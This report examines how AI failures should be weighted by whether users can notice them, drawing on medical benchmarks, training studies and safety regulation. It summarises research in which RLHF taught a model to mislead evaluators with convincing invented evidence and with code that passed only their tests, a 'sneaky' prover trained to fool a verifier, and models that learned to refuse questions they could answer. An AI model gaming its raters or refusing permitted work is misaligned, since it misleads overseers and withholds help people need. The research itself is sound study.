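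OpenAI has since published two more specialised benchmarks. OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) presents a set of mental health conversations that it developed with more than 80 licensed experts. HealthBench Professional has 525 tasks from physicians' own conversations with AI, and adjusts its scores for length so that long answers don't gain an advantage. In September 2026, Vellum, a company that sells tools for building AI products, listed these scores out of 100:

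| Who answered | HealthBench Professional |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 63.4 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 60.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 60.5 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 56.6 |

Physicians scored 43.7 on the same benchmark, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks*. The first figure in the table may be out of date, because OpenAI revised Astra's HealthBench results on 22 September due to a mistake in the test setup (OpenAI, *GPT-6 Astra System Card*, 2026).

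These scores show how well a model serves people who are fairly well placed to catch its mistakes. *InclusionMed* (2026), which sorts medical benchmarks by the people they concern, lists HealthBench Professional under healthcare professionals. A model could rank first in this table and still make errors that no parent would notice. The scoring code can also remove information about the user. *MDIA* (2026) found that OpenAI's reference code keeps only the user's last message, although 115 of the 525 cases have a follow-up message. If a user said in her first message that she was a student nurse, the model might never see it.

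### Refusals, which everyone notices

If failures were weighted only by whether the audience can notice them, refusals would add nothing to a model's total. Suppose model C refuses 10 of the 100 questions about medicines and gets the rest right. Every novice can see that C has not answered, so the notice rate is 100% and C's total is zero, compared with 2.0 for A. A developer could get a perfect score by training a model to refuse every question.

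Counting the harm to people who go without an answer changes the total. If half of them can't find the dose elsewhere in time, and going without does 60% as much harm as a wrong answer, C's total is 10 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 3.0, which is worse than A's but still better than B's. Many refusals would do less harm than this, and refusing is right when the model would otherwise have to guess. The tester therefore needs to rate the severity of both a wrong answer and no answer for each question.

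Existing benchmarks can already detect excessive caution. *LiveMedBench* (2026) lists it as one of seven causes of error in medical answers. OpenAI plots how safely its models handle harmful requests against how helpful they are with legitimate ones, so that a model can't look good just by refusing more. An audience-aware benchmark could publish the share of answerable questions that a model refused for each audience. This would also show whether the model was refusing novices while answering experts.

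### Rates that go out of date

Newer systems can make errors that are harder to notice. In Nguyen and Zang's tests, older software tended to produce non-words such as "bv" for "by", while general vision-language models more often wrote real words, such as "has" for "had". The rate at which readers notice the older software's errors would therefore overstate how easily they spot the newer ones.

Developers who kept their rates current by collecting user-reported errors would save effort but get a poor guide to danger, because users can only flag what they notice. *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), OpenAI's October system card, lists a hallucination test on cases that users had flagged. Such a test can show whether a new model still makes mistakes that people complained about, but not how many mistakes they missed. If novices flagged every error they noticed, they would report eight of A's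 errors and, on average, 0.6 of B's. B would look 13 times as safe, even though novices would have missed far more of its errors.

A better way is to rerun the panel for each major model, using that model's errors and a small private set of old ones. If new volunteers miss more of the old errors than earlier volunteers did, people have become less careful. If they catch the old errors as often but miss more of the new ones, the new errors are harder to notice. Each published rate should carry a date.

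The judge needs the same attention because it can change during a study. The company that provided Nguyen and Zang's judge replaced it partway through their study, so charges from the two versions weren't comparable. They trained a small model to imitate the judge and released it with fixed weights, so anyone can run the same version. It agreed with readers almost as well as the original (0.79 versus 0.81 in English).

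Errors are also much more common in a panel than in real use, which keeps volunteers alert. At a realistic error rate of 5%, however, collecting 600 judgements of errors would take 12,000 answers. A reasonable compromise is to test most kinds of error at a high error rate, and have a smaller group read a realistic mixture to find out how much less often they notice errors.

### Weights that flatter

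A's developer could gain an advantage by overstating the share of its users who are novices, and B's developer by overstating the share who are experts. The temptation is greatest when the company that designs a benchmark also sells models, a conflict of interest that *MDIA* raises about HealthBench Professional.

The main protection is to fix the audiences, severity scale and panel instructions before anyone runs the models, and to have someone other than the developer recruit the panel. Nguyen and Zang set some of their criteria for success in advance and report that they missed one. It required every general model's errors to count as worse than the older software's when both made the same number of errors, but the difference was clear in only 8 of 24 comparisons. If they had chosen the criterion afterwards, they could have described those eight as a success.

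Testers should also publish the point at which the ranking changes. For the two models here, they would report that A is safer if novices send more than one question in 18 and can correct every error they notice, or if novices send all the questions and can correct at least 55% of the errors they notice. A hospital that knows its staff could then choose B, and a parents' helpline could choose A, without relying on the developer's guess about who is asking.

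## Training a model with the audience in view

Training can penalise an error only if the people or programs rating the answers spot it. If they miss the same errors that novices miss, training may reward those errors and make them more common.

### When raters miss the errors

RLHF uses people's ratings in place of the truth, so an error that raters miss can receive as much reward as a right answer. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured this effect in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained Llama-2-7B, a small and now old model, to answer questions about long passages and argue for its answers. The reward came from a program that imitated people's judgements of such arguments. Afterwards, 35 evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had the passage and three minutes to decide which of two answers was right.

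After training, evaluators approved 6 percentage points more of the model's answers, but the model was hardly more accurate. On questions it got wrong both before and after training, evaluators accepted 41.0% of the earlier answers and 65.1% of the later ones. If not accepting an answer counts as noticing the error, evaluators noticed 59% of these errors before training and 35% after. Acceptance of wrong answers rose by a similar amount when the reward came from the general preferences of chatbot users. In a programming task, it rose from 29.6% to 47.9%.

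The flaws in the untrained model's arguments were often easy to spot, and one argument began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other. After training, the arguments were more consistent and the invented evidence was more convincing. In the programming task, training rewarded the model for passing two simple tests like those evaluators tend to write. One program from the trained model passed only 26.8% of the full set of tests, compared with 58.3% for the untrained model's program. But it passed every test the evaluators wrote, while they could easily find the mistake in the untrained model's program.

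These results are a warning about audience-aware weights as well as RLHF. If a developer measured a notice rate of 59%, set the weight from that rate and then trained the model on ratings, the model's errors would be much harder to notice than they were when the weight was set.

Novices' ratings probably do more damage than experts' ratings because novices miss more errors, but Wen and colleagues didn't test this by comparing evaluators of different ability. When they rewarded correct answers directly, the model became more accurate and its remaining errors misled people far less often, so the problem was the reward rather than reinforcement learning as such.

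### What a model inherits from its judge

Developers often use an LLM judge in place of human raters, and its mistakes can also affect the trained model. In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, Yue and Vance (2026) taught two small models to answer short factual questions or say "I don't know". An accepted answer earned 1 point, a rejected one 0, and "I don't know" half a point.

The judge estimated the probability that each answer was right and accepted the answer if that probability met a threshold set by the researchers. At the default threshold, the judge accepted many wrong answers and the models kept guessing. A strict threshold, at which the judge accepted only 35% of the untrained model's answers, taught them to abstain, but Llama-3.1-8B also learned to refuse questions it could answer. The training questions included twelve about the capitals of former states that it had answered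 correctly, and the judge rejected eleven of those answers. When tested after training on questions it had not been trained on, the model refused to name 98% of the former capitals it had previously got right, including Rome for the Roman Empire.

| What graded Llama's answers | Score on new questions | Former capitals refused |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (before training) | 80.7 | – |
| Answer key | 83.7 | 2% |
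| LLM judge, default setting | 81.7 | 0% |
| LLM judge, strict setting | 69.0 | 98% |
| The model's own most common answer | 82.9 | 11% |

The scores are out of 100, with 50 for each "I don't know". When the researchers stopped the model from saying "I don't know", it gave the right capital for 94% of those it had refused. They copied another strict judge's verdicts and changed only the twelve that concerned former capitals. Llama refused 31% of the unseen capitals when none of the twelve was a rejection, 85% when four were and 97% when all were. A majority vote of five judges didn't help, because the judges tended to reject the same right answers.

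Something similar could happen with medicines. If a judge wrongly rejected a few correct infant doses, the model might stop answering most questions about infants but still answer those about adults. Yue and Vance found that overall accuracy and abstention rates don't reveal this kind of loss. They recommend counting refusals separately for each kind of question, which would matter especially for topics that parents ask about but pharmacists don't.

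When a grader approved a wrong answer, the model learned it for that question, but only about 9% of the effect carried over to new questions. The form of an answer spread much more easily. When a grader rewarded long answers, the model gave longer answers to new questions in all eight runs. This fits Wen's results, since rewarding confident arguments can change how the model argues about everything, while approving one false date may do little harm beyond that question.

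Even training with graders that had the right answers corrected only about one answer in a hundred on new questions. A heavier penalty for misleading parents will therefore change whether and how a model answers them more than it will teach the model doses it doesn't know. These were small models answering short questions, and one attempt to find the same blind spots in a different refusal task was inconclusive.

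### Penalising errors, not complaints

Penalties based on users' complaints give the most weight to the errors users are most likely to notice, which are the wrong ones to prioritise, even if complaints are easy to collect. Suppose an assistant recommends the paracetamol overdose to 100 pharmacists and 100 parents, and everyone who notices the error complains. At the notice rates given earlier, the developer receives 90 complaints from pharmacists and 15 from parents. Training on these complaints would penalise the error six times as heavily when pharmacists receive it, which is roughly the reverse of the audience-aware weight.

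Dividing the complaints by the notice rates would correct the totals, since 90 ÷ 0.9 and 15 ÷ 0.15 both give 100. But it wouldn't identify the wrong answers that nobody complained about, so training would still treat the remaining 95 overdoses as good answers. The correction also fails if the notice rate changes. If parents' complaints fell from 15 to 5, the model might be making a third as many errors, or parents might be noticing a third as large a share of them. Wen's experiment shows that training on approval can lower the notice rate.

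The developer should therefore penalize the model only when its answer is wrong, and use the notice rate only to set the size of the penalty. A program can check a dose against a published dosing table. For harder questions, the developer needs experts with enough time to check the answers. Complaints are still useful for finding kinds of error to investigate.

An answer key can be wrong too. On one of Yue and Vance's question sets, the key rejected 37–39% of the answers that a closer check accepted. After training with this key, Llama abstained on 70% of new questions and scored slightly lower than before. A dosing table that accepted "5 ml" but not "one teaspoonful" could have the same effect.

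Even an accurate penalty can have unexpected effects. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) show mathematically that training can stall on mediocre outputs if the model produces them more often than the best ones. Partial credit can make this worse. If an assistant usually gives the right dose but leaves out how long to wait before the next one, rewarding those answers may slow its progress towards complete ones. They also show that rewards for outputs a model rarely produces have little influence on training. Multiplying the penalty by six for overdose advice that the model very rarely gives may therefore achieve little unless the developer finds questions that provoke it.

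### When to abstain

The clearest use of an audience-aware penalty is to decide how sure a model should be before it answers. If a right answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0 and a wrong answer loses *c*, a model with probability *p* of being right can expect this from answering:

*Expected score = p − c × (1 − p)*

This is above zero when *p* is greater than *c* ÷ (1 + *c*). To include the audience, suppose an unnoticed error loses 9 points and people correct every error they notice. Then *c* is 9 × (1 − notice rate).

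| Share of errors the reader notices | Penalty *c* | Answer only if confidence is above |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 0 |
| 80% | 1.8 | 0.64 |
| 15% | 7.65 | 0.88 |
| 0% | 9 | 0.90 |

The penalty for the reader who notices 15% of failures is more than four times that for the reader who notices 80%, but the model would treat the two readers differently only when its confidence fell between their thresholds of 0.64 and 0.88.

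The first row shows a fault in the rule. The model would always guess for a reader who notices every error, however poor the guess, because wrong answers would carry no penalty. Deducting half a point for each noticed error, to account for the reader's lost time, would raise this reader's threshold to 0.33 and barely change the threshold for the reader who notices 15% of errors.

This scoring rule adapts one that Kalai and colleagues at OpenAI proposed in 2025 to stop rewarding models for guessing, but makes the penalty depend on the reader. They state the penalty in the question partly to avoid judging how serious each error is. An audience-aware penalty requires that judgement again, so its developer has to defend both the 9 and the notice rate. Small arithmetic mistakes also matter. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) notes that the 2025 preprint printed a penalty of 2 for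 a threshold of 75%, when the formula gives 3. A penalty of 2 would make guessing worthwhile from 67% confidence.

A threshold is useful only if the model's confidence is accurate. A model that is 90% sure but right only 70% of the time would answer the reader who notices 15% of errors, and lose about 1.6 points per question on average. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) trains models to follow a requested threshold, and notes that its scoring rule gives a model a reason to abstain but doesn't ensure that the model can judge its chance of being right.

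Models from 2025 were badly overconfident on hard factual questions. When Kalai and colleagues stated the penalty for a wrong answer, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 all abstained more as it rose. But at penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero, so they would have done better by never answering. Scores improved when a model answered twice and abstained if its answers disagreed. With a penalty of 1, for example, this raised GPT-5's score from 0.18 to 0.30.

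The prompt's wording can also affect whether a model follows the threshold. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), researchers told models to defer, meaning pass a question to another model, if their confidence was below a stated level. With a prompt that worked for GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B deferred on fewer than 5% of questions until the level reached 80%, and on only 34.4% above that level. Of 20 rewordings, 13 made it defer on more than 80% of questions when the level was 100%.

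Yue and Vance's results suggest a way to build the threshold into training. They sampled 32 answers to each question from the untrained model. When at least 20 agreed, Yue and Vance rewarded the model for giving that answer, and otherwise they rewarded it for abstaining. On average, this worked almost as well as training with an answer key. For novices, a developer could require more agreement, using a set of checked answers to find the number at which the model is right 88% of the time. The developer would have to find this number separately for each model, because for one model on one question set, even an answer that 29 of the 32 samples agreed on was right only half the time.

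### Answers withheld from novices

A higher threshold for novices also makes the model withhold right answers from them. Suppose parents ask 100 questions about medicines, and the model is 95% sure on 60, 75% sure on 25 and 40% sure on 15. If its confidence is accurate, it answers 85 questions at the 0.64 threshold and 60 at the 0.88 threshold. Of the 25 extra answers it withholds at the higher threshold, about 19 would have been right and 6 wrong, and parents would have missed about 5 of the 6 errors. Withholding them is worthwhile only if missing an error is more than about 3.5 times as bad as losing a right answer.

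That is plausible for an overdose but not for most homework. The rule also treats going without an answer as harmless. If it carries a penalty of *w* points, the threshold falls to (*c* − *w*) ÷ (1 + *c*). In the earlier benchmark example, going without an answer did 30% as much harm on average as a wrong one. With a penalty of 9 for an unnoticed error, *w* is 2.7, and the novice's threshold drops from 0.88 to 0.57.

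This threshold is below the 0.64 for an expert who can easily look up the answer. The model may therefore need to answer a novice who has no other source at a lower confidence than it would an expert, even though the novice will miss more errors. So a developer shouldn't raise the threshold for novices without finding out what happens to them when the model abstains.

Training a model only on the harm of wrong answers would ignore this, and could teach it to refuse to tell patients what it tells professionals, as in Gringras's tests. A sensible compromise is to withhold only the part of an answer the model is unsure of. If it isn't sure of a dose, it can still tell a parent which number to look for on the label and when to call for urgent help.

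### Training for the person and the model together

In *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2020) worked out what a model should aim for when a person makes the final decision. In their setting, the person either accepts the model's recommendation or ignores it and solves the problem alone. A right decision earns 1 point, a wrong one loses *β*, and solving the problem alone subtracts a further *λ* for time and effort. A person working alone is right with probability *a*.

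Accepting a recommendation with confidence *h* is worth *h* − *β*(1 − *h*), and solving the problem alone is worth *a* − *β*(1 − *a*) − *λ*. The person should therefore accept when:

*h ≥ a − λ ÷ (1 + β)*

With a penalty of 9 and a cost of 0.5, a parent who would get a dose right half the time alone should accept any answer with a confidence of at least 0.45. If the same parent can call a pharmacist who is right 98% of the time, the threshold rises to 0.93, so people's alternatives to the model can matter more than their own knowledge.

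The formula also implies that if the person ignores every recommendation below 0.75 confidence, improving those recommendations achieves nothing. Bansal and colleagues trained simple classifiers to maximise the joint result of person and machine. The classifiers typically gave up accuracy on doubtful cases to make more confident, correct recommendations on others. The table shows results for three of their datasets, assuming a person who is always right, a penalty of 1 and a cost of 0.5.

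| Prediction task | Accuracy | Expected utility | Realized utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths in hospital | 88.1% → 87.7% | 0.694 → 0.760 | 0.800 → 0.765 |
| Credit risk | 72.9% → 48.2% | 0.487 → 0.500 | 0.575 → 0.500 |
| Reoffending | 66.9% → 49.9% | 0.485 → 0.500 | 0.520 → 0.500 |

Expected utility rose in all three, but realized utility, which counts the points the pair would actually earn, fell. The two measures differ because expected utility depends on the model's stated confidence. If a classifier is 80% confident in a right answer that the person accepts, the pair earns 1 point, but expected utility is only 0.6 because it includes the 20% chance of losing a point. On credit risk, the retrained classifier had low confidence in every prediction, so the person made every decision, although the classifier's recommendations had been helping before retraining.

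The mismatch remained when the researchers searched exhaustively for the best simple classifier, so it wasn't just a failure of the training method. Giving more weight to serious mistakes was also difficult, because the right weights depended on the classifier's own output. In early tests, repeatedly updating the weights tended to make training swing back and forth. An audience-aware weight could have the same problem, because training changes the errors, and therefore the notice rate and the weight. Developers should measure what people do with the finished model rather than rely on the score it was trained to maximise.

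Expected utility rose more when the simulated person was less accurate. On credit risk, it rose by 0.133 for a person who was right 80% of the time and by 0.013 for one who was always right. This supports designing for weaker audiences, but Bansal and colleagues tested no real people. They assumed that people fully trust confident recommendations, and they warn that this would be dangerous in practice. Novices may be the most likely to behave that way.

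An experiment supports the broader idea that the kind of error matters as well as the number. In *Comparing Zealous and Restrained AI Recommendations in a Real-World Human-AI Collaboration Task*, Xu, Lien and Höllerer (2023) had 78 professional annotators draw boxes around faces in videos so that software could blur them. One AI suggested many boxes, including false ones, while another suggested fewer but missed more faces. The annotators worked faster and found more faces with the first AI. They could delete a false box in two clicks, but adding a missing one could mean adjusting it across many frames.

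For a pharmacist, an assistant that lists too many possible drug interactions may likewise be better than one that leaves some out. This may not hold for parents, who may not recognise a false warning about a medicine as easily as anyone can see that a box doesn't contain a face. Training should favour errors that the actual audience can easily reject.

### Training for answers that people can check

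A developer can also train for legibility, so that the remaining errors are easier to notice. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) did this with school maths problems in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*. They first rewarded a model only for getting the right answer. Its accuracy rose, but its solutions became long and eventually almost unintelligible, and people given 45 seconds to check each one became slower and less accurate.

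Their alternative used two models. A large *prover* wrote solutions, and a much smaller *verifier* estimated whether each was right. The training repeated these steps:

1. Train the verifier to tell right solutions from wrong ones.
2. Instruct the prover to be helpful on some attempts, and reward right solutions that convince the verifier.
3. Instruct it to be sneaky on others, and reward wrong solutions that convince the verifier.
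4. Add the new solutions to the verifier's training material and start again.

The sneaky solutions exposed weaknesses in the verifier, so over time the prover needed more training to fool it. People also became faster and more accurate at checking the helpful solutions, which by the end were as easy to check as the original model's solutions and more often correct.

The method needs problems with known answers. When Kirchner and colleagues rewarded the prover only for convincing the verifier, people's accuracy didn't improve significantly from round to round, although that test had design flaws. A verifier a thousandth of the prover's size worked well, but one ten times smaller made training unstable, and one as large as the prover led to solutions that were hard to check. The human tests used paid contractors, so they don't show that a weaker verifier could stand in for a child.

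Legible solutions were less accurate than those from the model trained only to be right, a drop that the researchers call the *legibility tax*. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, put accuracy at about 60% for the legible model and 80% for the other. On 100 problems, that means 40 errors instead of 20. If readers missed 85% of the more accurate model's errors, they would miss 17. The legible model would mislead them less often only if they noticed more than 57.5% of its errors, compared with 15% for the other model. They would also lose 20 right answers, so a tax this large would be hard to justify for most audiences.

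Kim and Lee tried to avoid the tax by dividing the work between two models. The *solver* learned only to get the right answer. The *translator* learned to rewrite the solution so that a small verifier could check it, while keeping the solver's answer. The solver was right on 57.0% of test problems, and the translated solutions were right on 56.9%. Kim and Lee's version of the ordinary prover-verifier game reached 22.3%, but they acknowledge that part of the gap could be because the ordinary prover had no chance to reason before writing its proof.

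The translations weren't tested on people, so we don't know whether readers would notice more errors in them. The translator also keeps the solver's answer when it is wrong, as it was on 43% of the problems. A tidier account of a wrong answer could be more convincing, as it was for Wen's evaluators. A test should therefore measure how often people reject wrong translations as well as how easily they follow right ones.

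If translations help, the same solver could serve several audiences, with a different translation for each. A pharmacist and a parent would be told the same dose, so a wrong guess about which of them was asking would change only the explanation.

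## Risk assessments and rules that count the chance of correction

Engineers were scoring how easily faults can be caught long before chatbots were tested. Car makers set stricter requirements for a component if drivers would struggle to cope when it fails, and US law treats medical software differently depending on whether the user can check its advice. Some of these methods had problems that could recur when weighting AI failures by whether the audience can notice them.

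### Severity, occurrence and detection

*Failure mode and effects analysis* is a way of listing what could go wrong with a product and deciding what to fix first. The US military described an early version in 1949, NASA's contractors were using it by the early 1960s, and car makers took it up in the 1970s. In the car industry's version, engineers give each failure three scores from 1 to 10:

- *Severity* is how bad the consequences would be.
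- *Occurrence* is how often the failure is likely to happen.
- *Detection* is how likely the failure is to slip past the checks, with 10 for one that they would almost certainly miss.

Multiplying the scores gives a *risk priority number* between 1 and 1,000. The detection score works much like an audience-aware weight. If two faults are equally bad and equally common, the one harder to catch gets the higher number.

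The product can put faults in the wrong order. Suppose complete brake failure in a car scores 10 for severity, 2 for frequency because it rarely happens, and 2 for detection because the factory's tests nearly always catch it. A loud rattle in the dashboard scores 4 on all three scales. The brakes get 10 × 2 × 2 = 40 and the rattle gets 4 × 4 × 4 = 64, so a team working down the list would fix the rattle first. A harmless fault that nobody can detect could tie with the brakes, at 1 × 4 × 10 = 40.

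The scores are only ranks. Ten is worse than four, but brake failure isn't two and a half times as bad as a rattle. Real quantities give a more sensible answer. Count the harm of one rattle as 1. If brake failure did 10,000 times as much harm, affected one car in 100,000 and got past 5% of tests, its expected harm per car would be 0.005. If the rattle affected one car in 500 and got past 30% of tests, its expected harm would be 0.0006, about an eighth as much.

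In 2019, the American and German car industry associations published a joint handbook that replaced the product of the three scores with tables that assign each combination of scores a high, medium or low priority for action. The tables give most weight to severity, then to occurrence, and least to detection. If the brake fault's detection score were 7 and the rattle's were 9, the product would still put the rattle first, by 144 to 140, but the tables would give the brakes a high priority and the rattle a medium one. At the original scores both get a low priority, which is reasonable for the brakes only if the factory's tests are as good as the engineers believe.

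The residual-harm formula avoids this flaw if its severity scale measures harm, so that an error scoring 100 is ten times as bad as one scoring 10. Notice rates are proportions, but many severity scores, including Wang's and Bednarczyk's, are only ranks. A tester who has only ranks should use a table instead. The table could rate any error that could kill someone as high priority, unless the audience catches at least 99% of such errors, and errors that waste a few minutes as low priority.

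Detection can also mean two things. In an ordinary analysis of a design or a factory, it covers the maker's checks before the product goes on sale. The 2019 handbook added a supplement on faults that arise while people are driving, which rates how well the car or the driver can notice them in time. An AI developer needs both ratings. An overdose that its testers easily spot may still get past most parents, and the errors that reach the public are the ones the testers missed or left in.

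### Faults that drivers can handle

ISO 26262, an international standard for the safety of electronic systems in road vehicles, explicitly includes people's ability to prevent harm in its risk assessment. Engineers rate how badly a fault could hurt someone (S0 to S3), how often the car is in a situation where the fault would matter (E0 to E4), and its *controllability*, meaning how many drivers or other people on the road could usually avoid the harm (C0 to C3). Together, the ratings determine a safety level from A to D, with D requiring the strictest development and testing.

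Suppose a lane-keeping system could suddenly steer towards oncoming traffic. A collision could kill, so the severity is S3, and cars spend a lot of time on roads with oncoming traffic, so the exposure is E4. The required level then depends on how hard the system pulls at the wheel:

| Pull on the wheel | Class | Who can usually avoid harm | Safety level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barely perceptible | C0 | Drivers in general | None beyond normal quality control |
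| Gentle | C1 | At least 99% of drivers | B |
| Strong | C2 | At least 90% of drivers | C |
| Violent | C3 | Fewer than 90% of drivers | D |

At most 1% of drivers might fail to cope in class C1, and at most 10% in C2. The classes are broad, so engineers can often choose one without a precise figure, but demonstrating a class by experiment can require many drivers. If 29 randomly chosen drivers all avoided a collision, the engineers could be 95% confident that at least 90% of drivers would. They would need 299 drivers, all successful, to be equally confident about at least 99%.

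AI errors would rate poorly on this scale. The pharmacist in the earlier example catches 85.5% of overdoses in time and the parent catches 13.5%, but both belong in C3, so the pharmacist's expertise would not improve the rating. Even Deutsch and Oca's engineering students, who rejected 92% of wrong solutions when asked to judge them, would barely reach C2. This strictness makes sense for errors that could kill, because an audience that misses one in seven is a poor safeguard. For less serious errors the classes are too broad, since C3 includes both the pharmacist and the parent despite a sixfold difference in residual harm.

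The standard also assumes a licensed driver who is fit to drive and obeys the law. Governments enforce those conditions for drivers, but they don't require a licence to use a chatbot, so a ten-year-old can ask one about medicine.

Even among licensed drivers, an average can hide a group that can't cope. Suppose 5% of drivers have just passed their test, and only 40% of them could handle the strong pull, compared with 95% of other drivers. Overall, 92% of drivers could handle it, which puts the fault in C2. For the new drivers alone, it would be in C3, and the required level would rise from C to D. An "average user" standard for AI would fail children in the same way, so a developer should choose the class separately for each audience.

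Car makers can meet a stricter safety level without making the car worse for good drivers, apart from the cost. A chatbot's developer might try to meet a stricter level by refusing more questions, so needless refusals would also have to count as failures.

### Advice that a professional can check

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, which can include software. As Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), a commentary by a law firm, recounts, Congress removed some software from the definition of a device in 2016. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance that the agency issued on 29 January, explains how it interprets the exemption. To qualify, software must meet four conditions:

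1. It doesn't process medical images, or signals from laboratory tests and sensors.
2. It works from medical information, such as patient records and clinical guidelines.
3. It supports a health professional's decisions without replacing or directing the professional's judgement.
4. It lets the professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they don't rely mainly on the software.

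Software that gives such recommendations to patients or caregivers counts as a device, however clearly it explains the basis for them. A program that matched a child's weight to the dosing instructions for paracetamol could qualify for the exemption if it advised pharmacists, but not if it advised parents. Devices aren't banned, and the FDA has chosen not to enforce its requirements for some lower-risk software. The definition also depends on the maker's intended use, so a general chatbot may fall outside it even if many parents ask about doses.

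To meet the fourth condition, the FDA recommends that developers state who the software is for, what information it uses, and how they developed and tested it, in language the intended user can understand. The software should also point out missing or unexpected patient data. In one of the agency's examples, a program lists treatment options for kidney failure. It identifies the guidelines behind the list, shows how the patient matches their criteria, and indicates whether anything was missing from the medical record. A doctor could then spot that the program had used an old test result, which would be much harder with only a list of treatments.

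The professional also needs enough time to use this information. Software that estimates a patient's long-term risk of heart trouble from facts such as weight, smoking and blood pressure can avoid FDA oversight, but software that uses the same facts to predict trouble within the next 24 hours can't. The FDA also oversees software that recommends what to do about acute back pain after an injury, but not software that gives similar advice on chronic back pain. Urgency lowers both the notice rate and the recovery rate.

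Automation bias is central to the FDA's reasoning. The agency warns that people may follow wrong advice or fail to act because the software didn't prompt them, the same two errors that Rosbach and colleagues describe in pathology. It argues that urgent situations make this worse because the user has too little time to consider other information. It supports this claim with only one source, a 2004 conference paper on time-critical decisions, and time pressure had mixed effects in Rosbach's experiment. The general concern about automation bias has much better support, since doctors and radiologists accepted wrong AI advice in several of the experiments described earlier.

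The FDA has become more relaxed about software that offers only one recommendation. As FDA Law Blog's *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (2026) explains, in its 2022 guidance the agency objected to software that gave a single answer instead of a list of options. In the new version, it still treats a specific directive as a reason to regulate, but it doesn't intend to enforce the rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. An example is software that suggests one antibiotic for a doctor to consider.

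This is sensible when there is only one good option, because adding bad ones wouldn't help anybody. But the software may be wrong that there is only one, and a doctor who sees one antibiotic has nothing to compare it with. A list would help the public less than it would help doctors, since Bean's participants chose among a chatbot's suggestions only slightly better than chance.

The rule's biggest weakness is that people who can check advice may not do so. The doctors in Chanda's study could read the passages behind each answer and still changed some right answers to wrong ones. The FDA accepts that some developers may need to test whether professionals can review their software's reasoning, but sets no minimum share of errors that those professionals must catch.

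The rule also treats all health professionals alike, although the FDA's definition ranges from physicians and pharmacists to social workers and technologists. The guidance partly makes up for this by recommending explanations suited to the intended user. A yes-or-no rule is easier to enforce than a weighted one, but it gives the developer of an exempt product no reason to find out which professionals miss its errors.

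### What the EU asks about users

The EU's AI Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity, according to Eduverse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy*, a copy of the Act's opening chapter. This definition leaves room for the chance of correction, because an error that the user corrects in time may do no harm. A company estimating the probability of harm therefore has to consider how often users correct errors in time.

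The Act's strictest duties apply to *high-risk* systems, including AI in some regulated products and in uses such as hiring and exam marking. Article 9, whose current text is on the European Commission's *Article 9* page, requires *providers*, the companies that develop or sell these systems, to identify foreseeable risks and reduce them until the remaining risk is acceptable. In doing so, providers must consider the likely context of use and the technical knowledge, experience, education and training they can expect the *deployer* to have.

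A deployer is a person or organisation using the system under their own authority, except for personal, non-professional purposes. The provision is therefore a much better fit for a hospital that gives its pharmacists an assistant than for a parent who opens a chatbot at home. A provider could still consider the parent as part of the context of use.

Article 9 separately requires providers to consider whether the system, given its intended purpose, is likely to have an adverse impact on people under 18 and, as appropriate, on other vulnerable groups. This includes people who don't use the system themselves, such as a pupil whose exam it marks. But the article doesn't mention whether a child can notice an error, or how much more an error should count if the child can't. A provider could meet the duty by carefully measuring what children notice, but might instead try to meet it with a brief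 written reassurance.

The article is more useful on what to do about a risk. Providers should first remove or reduce it through design as far as is technically feasible, then control what they can't remove. They should also give deployers information and, where appropriate, training. Providers must test against measures and probability thresholds they set beforehand. One such threshold could limit the share of dangerous errors that a panel of users fails to notice.

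According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, providers must design high-risk systems so that the people supervising them can detect and deal with anomalies and remain aware of automation bias. Awareness may not be enough, since wrong suggestions misled even the trained physicians in Qazi's trial. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that the Act's focus on providers neglects how design and context cause the bias. An overloaded nurse may know about automation bias but have no time to check the system's suggestions.

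None of these high-risk duties applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which took effect in July, postponed them because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready:

| High-risk systems | Original date | Current date |
|---|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring and education | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

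*Digital Omnibus on AI*, a summary of the changes, gives the original dates. Under the amended rules, a type of system lawfully on the market before the date that applies to it can generally stay there until its design changes significantly. Some systems could therefore remain in use for years without an assessment under Article 9.

The July regulation also weakened a duty that already applied. Companies used to have to ensure that staff who work with AI knew enough about it. Now they have to take measures to support their staff's knowledge, but needn't guarantee any particular level. A provider that gives a low weight to failures that affect professional users therefore has less reason to assume that employers have trained those users to spot mistakes, and should measure what they catch.

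The high-risk rules will not apply to many of the products discussed here. Annex III covers systems that evaluate what students have learned, including when the results guide their teaching. It probably doesn't cover a homework tutor that only explains fractions, but it probably does cover one that marks pupils' work for a school and determines what they study next.

### What AI developers' own frameworks cover

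The leading AI companies publish frameworks that list the dangers they test for and the conditions that would stop them from releasing a model. The 2025 versions focus on catastrophes. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework tracks biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that improves itself, and it defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy also focuses on weapons and automated AI research. An overdose harms one child at a time, which is far below the scale of harm these frameworks address.

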